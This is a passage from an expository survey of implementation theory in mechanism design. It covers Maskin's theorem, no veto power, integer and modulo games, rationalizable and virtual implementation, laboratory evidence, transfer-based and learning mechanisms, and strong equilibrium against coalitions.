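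In both games, an agent who knows the others' numbers can make himself the winner, as long as he doesn't create a consensus by accident. He can avoid this by naming his favorite outcome together with a state for which f prescribes something else, because the consensus and reward-or-punish rules require agreement on a state and its prescribed outcome. In the example above, agent 2 can name b, state S and a large number. He then gets b instead of c, so the original profile is not an equilibrium.

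The new profile is not an equilibrium either, even though its outcome is the one the designer wants. Agent 3 prefers c and can win by naming a larger number, after which agent 1 or agent 2 would want to outbid him. The contest ensures that somebody wants to change his message whenever at least one agent who can enter it does not have his favorite outcome, but it does not select the right outcome.

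### No veto power and Maskin's theorem

The contest cannot upset a profile if everyone who could enter it already has his favorite outcome. Such an outcome must therefore be one that the designer accepts. No veto power guarantees this. A rule F satisfies it if the following holds for every outcome a, state θ and agent j:

if uᵢ(a, θ) ≥ uᵢ(b, θ) for every outcome b and every agent i other than j, then a ∈ F(θ).

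In *Nash Equilibrium and Welfare Optimality*, Maskin (1999) proved that monotonicity and no veto power are together sufficient for Nash implementation when there are at least three agents. No veto power gets its name because a single agent cannot veto an outcome that everyone else wants most.

Let f be the SCF and θ\* the true state. The previous section showed that a truthful consensus is an equilibrium, so f(θ\*) is an equilibrium outcome. It also showed that monotonicity gives some agent a reason to leave any false consensus whose outcome differs from f(θ\*). The proof must still cover profiles without a consensus.

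Suppose all agents except j agree on a state and its prescribed outcome. Each of the other n − 1 agents can enter the contest alone and obtain whatever he likes, so an equilibrium outcome must be the favorite of all n − 1 in state θ\*. By no veto power, it is f(θ\*). Under multilateral disagreement, any of the n agents can win the contest, so an equilibrium outcome must be everyone's favorite and, by no veto power, is again f(θ\*). The mechanism thus has no equilibrium with a wrong outcome. The same argument covers rules that accept several outcomes, if the designer lets the agents agree on any outcome that the rule accepts in the reported state.

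In the three-agent example, the favorites in state S are b for agent 1, d for agent 2 and c for agent 3. No two agents share a favorite, so the no-veto-power condition imposes no restriction in S, and no profile with any disagreement can be an equilibrium. In state T, agents 1 and 2 both rank b first, so the condition requires f to select b, which it does. Since f is also monotonic, the canonical mechanism implements it in Nash equilibrium.

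The mechanism may still have more than one equilibrium. In state T, agents 1 and 2 may report the truth while agent 3 asks for c. Agent 3 would gain from c if the other agents' report were true, so the designer refuses the request and carries out b. This is an equilibrium because agents 1 and 2 have their favorite outcome and agent 3 cannot obtain c by any request. Full implementation allows a lone dissenter here because it requires only that the equilibrium outcome be correct.

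According to Maskin and Sjostrom, Maskin's 1977 paper stated the theorem without a complete proof, which others supplied in the 1980s. Saijo (1988) extended the theorem to sets of outcomes of any size and greatly reduced the size of the messages the mechanism needs. The agents are arranged in a circle, and each reports only his own preference ranking and one neighbor's, instead of everyone's.

### How much no veto power excludes

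In economic applications, the no-veto-power condition usually imposes no restriction. If three people divide a stock of goods and each wants as much as possible for himself, no two of them have the same favorite division. The condition then never applies, and what the designer can implement depends only on monotonicity.

No veto power can matter more in voting. Suppose three voters choose among four candidates by Borda's rule, with four points for a first place and one for a last place. One voter ranks a first and b last, while the other two rank b first and a second. Candidate a wins with 10 points to b's 9, which violates no veto power because all voters but one rank b first. Borda's rule also violates monotonicity, but some implementable functions violate no veto power too. A dictatorial function is the simplest example. If the dictator's rankings are strict, the designer can implement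 it by letting him choose, even when everyone else agrees on a different favorite.

No veto power is therefore sufficient when combined with monotonicity, but it is not necessary. In 1990, Moore and Repullo found a condition that is both necessary and sufficient. As Maskin and Sjostrom explain it, when no veto power fails, the designer must change the canonical mechanism so that the lone dissenter can no longer obtain some outcomes.

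### Removing awkward outcomes

Suppose the rule accepts a in state θ, and all agents except j report θ and a. The reward-or-punish rule lets j obtain any outcome in his lower contour set Lⱼ(a, θ). An outcome c in this set is awkward if there is some state θ′ in which

- c is the best outcome for j within Lⱼ(a, θ),
- every other agent ranks c first among all outcomes, and
- the rule does not accept c.

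If j can obtain c, the mechanism has a bad equilibrium in state θ′, because j cannot improve on c by making another request and no other agent wants to enter the contest.

Maskin and Sjostrom illustrate this with three agents who choose among a, b and c and can rank them in any strict order. The rule accepts a if a majority prefers a to b, and b if a majority prefers b to a. It accepts c only if all three agents rank c first. The rule is monotonic, but it violates the no-veto-power condition because it can reject c even when two agents rank c first.

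| | State V | State W |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | b, a, c | b, c, a |
| Agent 2 | a, b, c | c, a, b |
| Agent 3 | a, b, c | c, a, b |
| Accepted outcome | **a** | **a** |

Suppose the true state is W, agents 2 and 3 report V, and agent 1 asks for c. The designer grants c because agent 1 prefers a to c in state V. In state W, agent 1 prefers c to a and cannot obtain b, while agents 2 and 3 already have their favorite outcome, so the profile is an equilibrium. But the rule does not select c in state W.

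The designer can remove this equilibrium by refusing c to agent 1 when the others report V. Agent 1 can then no longer change the outcome by objecting to that report. The designer does not need him as a whistle-blower, because if b should win instead of a, a majority must have moved to b, so agent 2 or agent 3 must now prefer b to a. That agent can object by asking for b, which the designer grants because he preferred a to b in state V.

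Let Cᵢ(a, θ) be agent i's lower contour set after the designer has removed the awkward outcomes. A rule is strongly monotonic if the following holds for every outcome a and all states θ and θ′:

if a ∈ F(θ) and Cᵢ(a, θ) ⊆ Lᵢ(a, θ′) for every agent i, then a ∈ F(θ′).

Strong monotonicity differs from Maskin monotonicity only in using Cᵢ(a, θ) instead of Lᵢ(a, θ). Because Cᵢ(a, θ) may be smaller, a rule can be monotonic without being strongly monotonic. Strong monotonicity is necessary for Nash implementation. With at least three agents, it is also sufficient if the possible preferences include every strict ranking. Danilov published this result in an equivalent form in 1992. The majority rule above satisfies strong monotonicity, so a designer can implement it even though it violates no veto power.

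If only some rankings are possible, one round of removals may not be enough. Once the dissenter has fewer options, his former second choice may become the best outcome he can reach, and it may be awkward too. The designer must also exclude an outcome from the whole mechanism if all agents rank it first in a state where the rule rejects it, because nobody would want to move away from it. Sjöström's 1991 algorithm repeats these removals until no more are needed. Its final sets give the necessary and sufficient condition for three or more agents in any environment.

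A rule can violate no veto power even when the designer has no awkward outcomes to remove. One example is the rule that accepts every outcome that all agents find at least as good as a fixed status quo. An agent who prefers the status quo can veto a proposal that everyone else ranks first. But whenever the rule accepts a in state θ, the status quo belongs to every dissenter's lower contour set at a. If c is the best outcome that the dissenter can obtain and the others rank c first, then everyone finds c at least as good as the status quo. The rule therefore accepts c, so c is not awkward. Hervé Moulin found a similar simplification for neutral voting rules, which treat all candidates alike. If there are at least three voters and all strict rankings are possible, a designer can implement a neutral rule exactly when it is monotonic.

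### A simpler condition with lotteries

Awkward outcomes are much easier to find if the designer can use lotteries. In the majority example, suppose agent 1 may ask for a lottery that gives b with a small probability and c otherwise. If the others' report of V were true, he would still prefer a for certain, as long as the probability of b is small enough. In state W, he prefers this lottery to c alone, because he ranks b first. But agents 2 and 3 want c for certain, so they now have a reason to enter the contest. This removes the bad equilibrium without changing what agent 1 may obtain with certainty.

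In *Nash implementation by stochastic mechanisms*, Xiong turned this advantage into a necessary and sufficient condition for SCFs that themselves prescribe no lotteries. He assumes at least three agents, a finite set of outcomes, and agents who compare lotteries by expected utility. For each agent i and state θ, let L̂ᵢ(θ) be the set of lotteries that i finds no better than f(θ) in that state. Xiong makes one exception. He reduces the set to f(θ) alone if f(θ) is among i's worst outcomes in θ, and in some state i is indifferent among all those worst outcomes while every other agent ranks each of them first. The designer can implement f exactly when the following holds for all states θ and θ′:

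if every lottery in L̂ᵢ(θ) is no better than f(θ) for agent i in state θ′, and this is true of every agent i, then f(θ) = f(θ′).

Apart from the exception, this is Maskin monotonicity applied to lotteries. The exception has no effect if all rankings of outcomes are strict, since each agent then has only one worst outcome and can obtain nothing else when f selects it. Xiong's result requires that the designer can use lotteries with any probabilities, so it does not replace Moore and Repullo's condition when the designer cannot use lotteries.

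### When agents randomize

The proof of Maskin's theorem assumes that every agent knows exactly which messages the others will send. In a mixed-strategy equilibrium, agents choose their messages at random, so each knows only the probabilities of the others' messages. The modulo game is especially vulnerable to mixed-strategy equilibria.

Suppose the true state in the three-agent example is S. Each agent names his favorite outcome together with state S, so agent 1 names b, agent 2 names d and agent 3 names c. Since f prescribes a in S, no two of these messages can support a consensus, and no agent can create one by deviating alone. Each agent also picks a number from 1 to 3 uniformly at random. Whatever number an agent chooses, the sum is equally likely to leave each remainder, so he cannot change his one-third chance of winning. Naming a less preferred outcome would only hurt him. These strategies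 therefore form an equilibrium in which b, c and d each occur with probability one third and the prescribed outcome a never occurs.

In the integer game, an agent could upset this arrangement by naming a larger number than anyone else. But even the integer version of the canonical mechanism can have bad equilibria in mixed strategies. An agent may not know whether he will be a lone dissenter or take part in a contest, and the best request may differ between the two.

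In state T, agent 1 ranks b above c and c above a. If agents 2 and 3 both report S, he should ask for c, because the designer would refuse b and leave him with a. If they disagree with each other, he should ask for b and name a large number. Suppose b is worth 3 to him, c is worth 2 and a is worth 0, and the others agree on S half the time. If his number is large enough to win every contest, asking for b gives him 1.5 on average, while asking for c gives him 2. He therefore asks for c, and gets c even in contests where he could have had b. The proof then cannot conclude that everyone who could win a contest already has his favorite outcome.

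Maskin and Sjostrom present a version of Maskin's repair, which lets agents make their requests depend on what the others report. Each agent submits a state, an outcome, a positive integer and a plan. The plan specifies one outcome in his lower contour set for every state and outcome on which the others might agree.

- If all agents, or all but one, announce the same state, an accepted outcome and the number 1, and any remaining agent also announces 1, the designer carries out that outcome.
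- If the remaining agent announces a larger number, she carries out what his plan names for the others' report.
- In all other cases, the agent with the largest number gets the outcome he named separately from his plan.

Agent 1 can now plan to ask for c if the others agree on S, and to name b if there is a contest. Neither plan makes him worse off in the other situation. If the others randomize over finitely many messages, he can also name a higher integer than any they might use. If they randomize over infinitely many, he can still make his chance of losing as small as he likes.

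Every message profile that occurs with positive probability in equilibrium must therefore satisfy the conditions in Maskin's proof. If the agents agree, the outcome is the best that each could have obtained by objecting, so monotonicity makes it acceptable. Otherwise, at least n − 1 agents get their favorite outcome, so the no-veto-power condition makes it acceptable. Xiong proves that with lotteries, the choice of definition no longer matters, and an SCF is implementable in mixed strategies exactly when it is implementable in pure ones.

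### When agents' beliefs may be wrong

Nash equilibrium requires each agent to choose a best reply to his beliefs about the others' messages, and it requires those beliefs to be correct. Rationalizability drops the second requirement. A message is rationalizable if it is a best reply to some belief that gives positive probability only to rationalizable messages of the other agents. A mechanism implements an SCF in rationalizable messages if every combination of such messages leads to the outcome the SCF prescribes.

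The ordinary integer game does not meet this standard. An agent who expects the others to disagree and name numbers up to 10 can reasonably name 11, and another who expects 11 can reasonably name 12. Their beliefs cannot all be correct, but each message is a best reply to some belief, so rationalizable play may end in a contest with an undesirable winner.

Bergemann, Morris and Tercieux solved this problem in 2011 by adding a chance of a bad outcome to the prize. Xiong (2023) describes their construction in *Rationalizable implementation of social choice functions*. The winner of the contest names an outcome z and another positive integer n (not the number of agents). He receives z with probability (n − 1)/n and the bad outcome with probability 1/n. The designer chooses the bad outcome, which may itself be a lottery, so that no agent ranks it first in any state. A larger n is always better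 for the winner, so he has no best choice. For example, if z is worth 10 to him and the bad outcome is worth 0, n = 2 gives him 5 on average, n = 10 gives him 9 and n = 100 gives him 9.9.

The designer changes the reward-or-punish rule in the same way. A lone dissenter receives his request with probability (n − 1)/n and an inferior lottery from his lower contour set with probability 1/n. An agent who expects to be a dissenter or to win a contest has no best reply, so no message that relies on such an expectation is rationalizable, and only messages that support a consensus remain.

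Removing a false consensus requires a stricter form of monotonicity. If f(θ) and f(θ′) differ, some agent must rank an outcome or lottery strictly below f(θ) in state θ and strictly above it in state θ′. Bergemann and colleagues proved that this condition is necessary, and that it is sufficient if f never gives any agent his worst outcome and never prescribes the same outcome in two states. The function in the three-agent example meets all these conditions, including the requirement that the changes in ranking be strict. A designer who can use lotteries can therefore implement f in rationalizable strategies as well.

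The restriction on worst outcomes is there because no message can make an agent worse off if f gives him his worst outcome in the true state and he expects the others to bring it about. Every message is then rationalizable for him, so his report contains no information. In the same paper, Xiong shows that the designer should ignore him, though she does not know in advance whom to ignore. In one of his examples with four agents, the prescribed outcome is the worst for agent 4 in one state, for agent 3 in another and for agent 2 in a third. The designer accepts a report of each state if the three agents who do not get their worst outcome in that state agree on it.

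Xiong's general condition for functions that prescribe a different outcome in every state follows the same logic. For each true state, the designer must be able to order the false states so that objections rule them out one at a time. At each step, the objector must be an agent who does not receive his worst outcome in any remaining state. Xiong adds a separate condition for states in which only one agent has anything to lose.

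With two agents, rationalizable implementation can fail even where Nash implementation succeeds. Jain, Korpela and Lombardi (2022), in *An Iterative Approach to Rationalizable Implementation*, construct a function that prescribes b in two states and a in a third. Suppose agent 1 sends his equilibrium message for one of the b states and agent 2 sends hers for the other. The designer can punish this mismatch with a bad outcome under Nash implementation, but under rationalizable implementation it must also lead to b. The two messages then form a Nash equilibrium in the third state, where the designer wants a. Jain and colleagues also give a necessary and sufficient condition for rationalizable implementation with two or more agents.

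### Are missing best replies a legitimate tool?

All these constructions remove bad outcomes by ensuring that somebody always wants to change his message. It is less clear what rational agents would do in such a contest. If an agent believes that his opponents may name arbitrarily large numbers, every number he could choose is worse than some larger one. In theory, the contest has no equilibrium, but this does not explain how the agents would return to a consensus.

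In *Implementation in Undominated Strategies*, Jackson (1992) showed how much such constructions can distort a result. He assumed only that agents avoid weakly dominated messages. A message is weakly dominated if another does at least as well whatever the others send, and better in at least one case. Under a basic condition on preferences, a designer who may use any mechanism can then implement any social choice rule. Jackson traced this result to "tail-chasing" constructions that reward the highest integer. A message with the number 5 may be dominated by the same message with 6, which is dominated by the same message with 7, and so on. Agents are therefore assumed to avoid every message in the sequence, although it never leads to an undominated message that they could use instead.

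Jackson proposed considering only bounded mechanisms, in which each dominated message is dominated by some undominated message. *Implementation in Undominated Strategies* shows that, under this restriction, a designer can implement an SCF only if honest reporting is a dominant strategy. Under the assumptions of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, this leaves only dictatorial functions. Nearly all of the positive result therefore depended on the integer construction.

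This criticism applies less to Maskin's theorem, because monotonicity is necessary whatever mechanism the designer uses. Maskin and Sjostrom want to find the limits of implementation, and even an unrealistic mechanism helps with that by showing that monotonicity rules out almost everything that cannot be implemented. But the theorem gives a designer little reason to use the canonical mechanism, and Jackson's result shows that a function may not be implementable without such devices.

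*Nash equilibrium and mechanism design* (Maskin, 2009) argues that the usual weaknesses of Nash equilibrium are much less troublesome in mechanism design than in most other applications. This supports using Nash equilibrium, but not the integer game in particular. Mechanisms with finitely many messages answer Jackson more directly, and *Börgers's Open Question Resolved* (Xiong, 2025) shows that they can achieve positive results under weaker assumptions than researchers had thought necessary.

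### The canonical mechanism in the laboratory

Cabrales, Charness and Corchón (2003), in *An experiment on Nash implementation*, tested whether students in Barcelona could use a version of such a mechanism with a modulo game. The students played in groups of three, with three possible outcomes and three states, called red, yellow and green. A blind draw from a box of colored cards determined the state, and all participants saw the result. The table shows which outcome the social choice function prescribed in each state and how well that outcome suited each player.

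| State | Prescribed outcome | Best for | Second-best for | Worst for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | **a** | Player 1 | Player 3 | Player 2 |
| Yellow | **c** | Player 2 | Player 1 | Player 3 |
| Green | **b** | Player 3 | Player 2 | Player 1 |

Each player announced a state, an outcome and a number from 1 to 3. If at least two agreed on a state, the designer carried out the outcome prescribed for that state, except that one designated player could change it by dissenting. For example, only player 1 could change the outcome prescribed for red. If red was the true state, that outcome was already his favorite, so he had no reason to change it. If all three players announced different states, the modulo game determined the outcome.

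The experiment had four sessions with 15 participants each. Participants played ten rounds in groups of three, and no group had the same three members twice. In two of the sessions, a player who dissented without the power to change the outcome paid a small fine. Without the fine, such a player would lose nothing by lying when everyone else told the truth.

| | Without fine | With fine |
|---|---|---|
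| Prescribed outcome occurred | 68 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Modulo game decided | 18% | 7% |
| Truthful reports, all players | 57% | 67% |
| Truthful reports by the player who gets his best outcome | 93% | 90% |
| Truthful reports by the player who gets his second-best outcome | 55% | 66% |
| Truthful reports by the player who gets his worst outcome | 23% | 44% |

The mechanism did better than an uninformed planner could have. Always choosing the outcome for the most common state would have succeeded at most 60% of the time in any session. Most participants seem to have understood the rules. On average, 84% of the outcomes they named were their true favorites, which was the sensible choice in case a modulo game was played.

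But the theory only partly explains this success. In every pure-strategy equilibrium, all three players tell the truth, but 55 of the 68 successes without the fine, and 60 of the 80 with it, came from profiles that were not such equilibria. The prescribed outcome usually occurred because the most favored player and at least one of the others told the truth. Cabrales and colleagues suggest that the players were mildly averse to risk and had some taste for honesty. Risk aversion would lead players to avoid the modulo game, and a taste for honesty would explain why some told the truth even when it led to their worst outcome and lying would have earned them at least as much.

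As the theory would predict, the fine helped most among players who stood to receive their worst outcome, since they could no longer dissent for free. Their rate of truthful reporting nearly doubled. But the contest is unusually easy to avoid in a group of three, where only two reports must match. In a group of ten, nine must match. Cabrales and colleagues acknowledge that this could make success harder, though they expect that wanting to avoid the contest might also lead more players to report truthfully.

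## Mechanisms that avoid integer games

An integer game removes a bad equilibrium by giving some agent an endless series of better messages. A designer who avoids integer games may have to assume more about how the agents choose, accept a small chance of the wrong outcome, or rely on money and lotteries.

### Bounded mechanisms and undominated play

In a bounded mechanism, every dominated message is dominated by some undominated message. Every finite mechanism is bounded, because a sequence of messages in which each dominates the last must end. The modulo game is finite but can have bad mixed equilibria, so boundedness alone does not exclude them.

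A Nash equilibrium is undominated if none of its messages is weakly dominated. Maskin monotonicity is no longer necessary for implementation in undominated Nash equilibrium. If an outcome rises in an agent's ranking, the message that led to it remains a best reply, but it may become weakly dominated, and then the designer can assume the agent won't send it. Maskin and Sjostrom describe how Thomas Palfrey and Sanjay Srivastava used this fact in 1991 to implement, with at least three agents, almost any rule that satisfies no veto power.

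Their mechanism is unbounded. Each agent states his own preferences twice and names an integer. A higher integer makes the designer more likely to act on one statement than on the other. An agent who lies in the second statement always does better with a higher integer, so the mechanism has the same defect as an integer game.

Matthew Jackson, Palfrey and Srivastava removed this defect in *Undominated Nash Implementation in Bounded Mechanisms* (1994). Their conditions hold in almost all economic environments, for which they also give a particularly simple mechanism. Maskin and Sjostrom present this mechanism for two agents who divide a stock of goods and always want more. The SCF must depend only on the agents' rankings and always give each agent something. Each agent either reports both agents' preferences or proposes two divisions of the goods.

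- If both report preferences, the designer checks what each agent says about the other against what the other says about himself. An agent whose statement does not match receives nothing. An agent whose statement matches receives his share under the SCF, calculated from the other agent's report.
- If only one agent reports preferences, the other receives nothing. The agent who reported receives his share of whichever proposed division is better for him according to his own report.
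- If both propose divisions, both receive nothing.

Proposing divisions is dominated, because an agent who does so always receives nothing. Lying about one's own preferences is also dominated. Suppose agent 1 prefers apples to pears but reports the opposite. If agent 2 reports preferences, the lie doesn't affect what agent 1 receives. But if agent 2 proposes two divisions, one giving agent 1 six apples and the other six pears, the lie gets agent 1 the pears. Both agents therefore report their own preferences truthfully. Each then receives something only if his report of the other's preferences matches the other's own report, so the only undominated Nash equilibrium is fully truthful.

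The mechanism gives agent 1 only a weak reason to be honest, because he gains from honesty only if agent 2 proposes divisions, which agent 2 should never do. If agent 1 is sure that agent 2 will report preferences, he is indifferent between the truth and a lie. If both agents say that agent 1 prefers pears, neither can gain by changing his report alone, so only the assumption that agents avoid dominated messages rules out this equilibrium. Maskin and Sjöström call this the mechanism's most disturbing feature. They note that a 1994 mechanism by Sjöström avoids the problem when there are at least three agents. In that mechanism, each agent reports his own preferences and those of two neighbors, and the only dominated messages are those in which he lies about himself.

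### Accepting a small chance of error

The designer can also relax her goal. An SCF is virtually implementable if, however small a margin of error she sets, she can fully implement some function that stays within that margin in every state. The margin measures the distance between lotteries, so she might choose the prescribed outcome with probability 99% and leave 1% for other outcomes.

This small concession makes monotonicity much less restrictive. In the earlier plurality example, candidate a lost to b because two voters changed their ranking from c, b, a to b, c, a. Since a had not fallen in anyone's ranking, no voter could expose a false report of the old state. Suppose the designer responds to that report with a lottery that picks a with probability 98% and b and c with probability 1% each. One of the two voters can ask the designer to move the 1% from c to b. He would dislike this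 change under his old ranking but likes it under his new one, so his request shows that the report is false.

Maskin and Sjostrom use this idea to prove a theorem due to Dilip Abreu and Arunava Sen and to Hitoshi Matsushima. The theorem requires at least three agents who compare lotteries by expected utility and are never indifferent among all outcomes. The designer can then virtually implement in Nash equilibrium any rule that depends only on how the agents rank lotteries. The no-veto-power condition imposes no restriction, because no agent has a favorite among the lotteries that give every outcome some chance. An agent would always like to shift a little more probability to his favorite outcome.

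The designer must sometimes implement an outcome she does not want, even when everyone has told the truth. This short proof relies on Maskin's theorem and therefore uses the integer game again, although the original work used better-behaved mechanisms.

### Many small decisions and a small fine

Abreu and Matsushima (1992), in *Virtual Implementation in Iteratively Undominated Strategies*, proved that with at least three agents and very weak restrictions on preferences, a designer can virtually implement any SCF using a finite mechanism. Agents need only repeatedly discard strictly dominated messages. This rules out bad Nash equilibria, including those in mixed strategies.

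The designer splits the decision into many small parts and fines whoever lies first. In the three-agent example, suppose the agents also care about money, and none would pay more than 10 to replace one outcome with another. The agents send all their messages at the same time. Each agent reports the state 100 times, in reports numbered 1 to 100. Agent 1 also says whether he prefers a or c, and agent 2 says whether he prefers b or d. The truthful answers are a and d in state S, and c and b in state T.

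- With probability 0.5%, the designer carries out agent 1's answer, and with probability 0.5% agent 2's.
- Otherwise, she draws a number from 1 to 100 and looks at the three reports with that number. She carries out the outcome that f prescribes for the state that at least two agents named.
- She checks agent 1's reports against agent 2's answer, and the other agents' reports against agent 1's answer. An agent pays 0.001 for each report that contradicts the answer. He pays another 0.10 if nobody contradicted that answer in a report with a lower number than his first contradiction.

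An agent's own answer never affects his fines, and he may receive the outcome he names, so both answers are truthful. An agent who plans to lie in report 1 would do better to tell the truth in it, whatever the other two do. If neither of them lies in that report, they outvote him, and he saves at least 0.001 by telling the truth. If both lie, he cannot change the result, and telling the truth saves him both fines. His report matters only if exactly one of them lies. In that case it determines 0.99% of the outcome, which is worth at most 0.099 to him, while telling the truth saves him 0.101 because the other liar is then the first.

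Everyone therefore tells the truth in report 1. Once the agents understand this, the same argument applies to report 2, and so on to report 100. In state S, nobody pays a fine, and the designer gets a with probability 99.5% and d with probability 0.5%, even though all three agents would rather have b.

The designer can reduce the error by acting on the two answers less often. She can also reduce the fine, but a fine of 0.01 would require 1,000 reports instead of 100. If money is unavailable, she can punish an agent by moving a little probability to an outcome he dislikes. In 1994, Abreu and Matsushima showed that small fines can implement any social choice function exactly if agents also discard weakly dominated messages.

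Sefton and Yavaş (1996), in *Abreu–Matsushima Mechanisms*, note that such mechanisms can make any desired outcome the only rationalizable one in a broad class of games. But the mechanisms require agents to reason through many steps. In the example, an agent tells the truth in report 100 only after 100 earlier rounds of elimination. If the agents stop after ruling out lies in the first five reports, the other 95, which decide most of the outcome, can still be false.

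Glazer and Rosenthal (1992), in *A Note on Abreu-Matsushima Mechanisms*, objected that repeated elimination is a controversial prediction in the resulting games. They pointed to paradoxes that arise from assuming that all players are rational and know this about one another. Abreu and Matsushima (1992), in *A response to Glazer and Rosenthal*, answered that conventional decision theory accepts this kind of reasoning and that the paradoxes do not apply because the agents move simultaneously. In a game with several stages, a player may have to explain a move that no rational opponent would make, but here no agent sees another's message before sending his own. The reply meets the logical objection, but it gives no reason to expect real people to carry out 100 steps of reasoning.

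### Cross-checking reports with money

Chen, Kunimoto and colleagues (2021) explain in *Maskin Meets Abreu and Matsushima* that exact implementation of non-monotonic functions in undominated or subgame-perfect equilibrium is also fragile. If it must survive slight doubts among the agents about the state, monotonicity becomes necessary again. They therefore accept monotonicity and ask whether a finite mechanism can achieve exact implementation in Nash equilibrium, including mixed equilibria.

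It cannot do so in every setting. An example by Jackson has two agents and four outcomes, and f prescribes a in state P and c in state Q.

| | State P | State Q |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | a, b, then c and d tied | a, b, then c and d tied |
| Agent 2 | a, b, d, c | b, a, then c and d tied |
| Outcome that f prescribes | **a** | **c** |

The function is monotonic, but in state Q both agents find c no better than any other outcome. Any finite mechanism that produces a in state P contains a smaller game in which each agent uses only messages to which the other has a reply that leads to a or b. This smaller game is finite, so it has an equilibrium in state Q, possibly in mixed strategies. That equilibrium must produce a or b with positive probability, since otherwise agent 2 would change his message to make one of them possible. Neither agent would switch to a message outside the smaller game,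 because he could then get only c or d. The full mechanism therefore has a bad equilibrium in state Q.

Money and lotteries remove this obstacle. Chen and colleagues assume that agents value money independently of the other outcomes and that the designer can impose transfers. They prove that, with finitely many states and at least two agents, a finite mechanism can implement a social choice function in mixed-strategy Nash equilibrium if and only if the function is monotonic. Monotonicity is defined here over outcomes that include lotteries and transfers.

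Each agent sends a self-report of his own preferences and a state report of everyone's. The designer draws two agents at random, first i and then j. Agent j has an objection if, with the preferences in his self-report, he would want to expose i's state report by asking for another outcome. If the two state reports agree and j has no objection, the designer carries out what f prescribes. Otherwise, she usually carries out j's best objection to i's state report, judged by the preferences in j's self-report, or what f prescribes for i's state report if j has no objection.

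With a small probability, the designer instead chooses a lottery based on agent i's or j's self-report. She designs these lotteries so that each agent strictly prefers the one meant for his true preferences. She always chooses one of these lotteries if i's state report describes a combination of preferences that cannot occur.

The designer also compares what the state reports say about each agent. If the state reports of agents i and j describe j differently, j pays a large amount. Agent i receives this payment if his description matches j's self-report. Otherwise, i also pays that amount, and the designer keeps both payments. Each payment exceeds anything an agent could gain by changing the outcome.

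The transfers give agents a reason to match their state reports to truthful self-reports. In the three-agent example, suppose the true state is T but every agent reports state S. Agent 1 benefits from a truthful self-report, because it allows him to object and obtain c. Agents 2 and 3 can then each earn a payment from him by correcting the part of their state reports that describes him. Once they do, he must correct his own state report to avoid paying, so the false consensus on S cannot last.

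This also works when agents randomize. A false self-report can occur in equilibrium only if it never affects the outcome, which requires that the state reports agree and nobody objects. If disagreement or an objection could occur, the self-reports involved would be truthful, and the transfers would make the state reports consistent and correct. In every equilibrium, therefore, the state reports agree and nobody objects, and monotonicity ensures that the outcome is the prescribed one. No agent pays or receives a transfer in equilibrium. Chen and colleagues also show that their implementation still works under slight uncertainty about the state.

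The designer still needs agents who could pay transfers. With at least three agents, she can make the transfers as small as she likes if the SCF is monotonic even when transfers are not allowed. If there are at least three agents and they do not randomize, she can use a simpler mechanism, in which each agent reports only the state and pays a penalty for disagreement. Like the modulo game, this simpler mechanism has unwanted mixed equilibria.

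### Agents who learn from regret

Even a finite mechanism may fail if the agents cannot work out its equilibrium. Banerjee, Chen and Sun (2025), in *Correlated equilibrium implementation*, therefore designed a mechanism for agents who follow a simple learning rule. In a correlated equilibrium, the agents' messages may depend on related signals, as if a mediator drew a message profile at random and told each agent only his own part. The arrangement is an equilibrium if no agent can gain by sending a different message, given what he can infer from his own part about the others' messages. Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell had earlier shown that players who learn from regret approach this kind of equilibrium.

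Every Nash equilibrium, pure or mixed, is also a correlated equilibrium, so monotonicity remains necessary. Banerjee and colleagues prove that it is also sufficient if the designer can use lotteries and transfers. In their mechanism, each agent reports everyone's preferences twice. The designer uses one report to choose the outcome and the other to check it.

Each agent describes his own preferences, and if his description supports an objection to another agent's outcome report, that other agent pays a large penalty. This penalty does not catch lies that only the liar himself could expose. The designer also compares each agent's outcome report with his own checking report, so that an agent can object to his own outcome report. If he does, any other agent who misdescribes him in a checking report pays a tiny fine, so the others describe him correctly. He then pays a large penalty because their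 description contradicts his outcome report, and he does better by correcting it.

Banerjee and colleagues simulated a sale in which the good costs the seller 2 or 8 and is worth 12 or 20 to the buyer. The parties should always trade, at a price of 6 if the cost and value are both low and 10 otherwise. In the simulated state, the cost was 8 and the value 12. If both parties claim that the cost is 2, the price is 6 and the seller loses 2. He can object by asking to sell half the good for 3, which reduces his loss to 1. A seller with a cost of 2 would not make this request, because he would earn 2 instead of 4.

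The simulated players began by choosing messages at random. After each round, each player calculated his regret for every message, which is how much more he would have earned on average if he had always sent that message and the other player's messages had stayed the same. He then chose among the messages with positive regret, each with a probability proportional to its regret. He did not need to know the other player's preferences.

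| Mechanism | Rounds until play settled on the right messages | Transfers during learning |
|---|---|---|
| Banerjee and colleagues | About 200 | Lowest |
| Chen and colleagues | Typically 2,500 or more | Significantly higher |
| Variant in the style of Abreu and Matsushima | About 5,000 | Continued throughout |

The variant always has a small probability of using the truth-revealing lotteries, so it achieves only virtual implementation. Its transfers exceeded the gains from trade.

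These results support using the new mechanism to speed up learning, but they cover only one of the four possible states. The price rule is not monotonic across all four, so no mechanism can implement the whole rule in correlated equilibrium. If the value is 20 and the cost is 2, nobody can expose a false claim that the value is 12, because the buyer cannot ask for more than the whole good, as in the earlier machine example. The players also learn only by facing the same state repeatedly, so even 200 rounds are too many for a committee that makes a decision once.

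Agents can coordinate their messages in a correlated equilibrium, but the equilibrium condition rules out only gains from one agent deviating alone. The guarantees for undominated play, virtual implementation and cross-checked reports also cover only single deviators, so a group might still gain by lying together.

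## Testing a mechanism against coalitions

A group can escape fines and cross-checks by choosing messages that agree with one another. A designer who expects the agents to talk beforehand therefore needs a mechanism with a strong equilibrium in every state. She can rule out a social choice function without considering any mechanism if, in some state, all the agents prefer an outcome that the function prescribes in another state. For a particular mechanism, she should also check what two agents can achieve by deviating together.

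### When everyone prefers another state's outcome

Suppose a mechanism implements f in strong equilibrium. In state T, the agents send some message profile that leads to f(T). The outcome function depends only on the messages, so the same profile also leads to f(T) when the state is S. If every agent strictly prefers f(T) to f(S) in state S, they can all switch to that profile and gain. No profile with outcome f(S) is then a strong equilibrium in S. A designer can therefore implement f in strong equilibrium only if the following holds for all states θ and θ′:

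at least one agent i has uᵢ(f(θ), θ) ≥ uᵢ(f(θ′), θ).

The function in the three-agent example violates this condition. It prescribes *a* in state S and *b* in state T, but in S all three agents rank *b* above *a*. The canonical mechanism implements this function in Nash equilibrium, but no mechanism implements it in strong equilibrium. The designer cannot remove *b*, because she needs it in state T, and she cannot rely on an objection from outside the coalition, because it includes all three agents.

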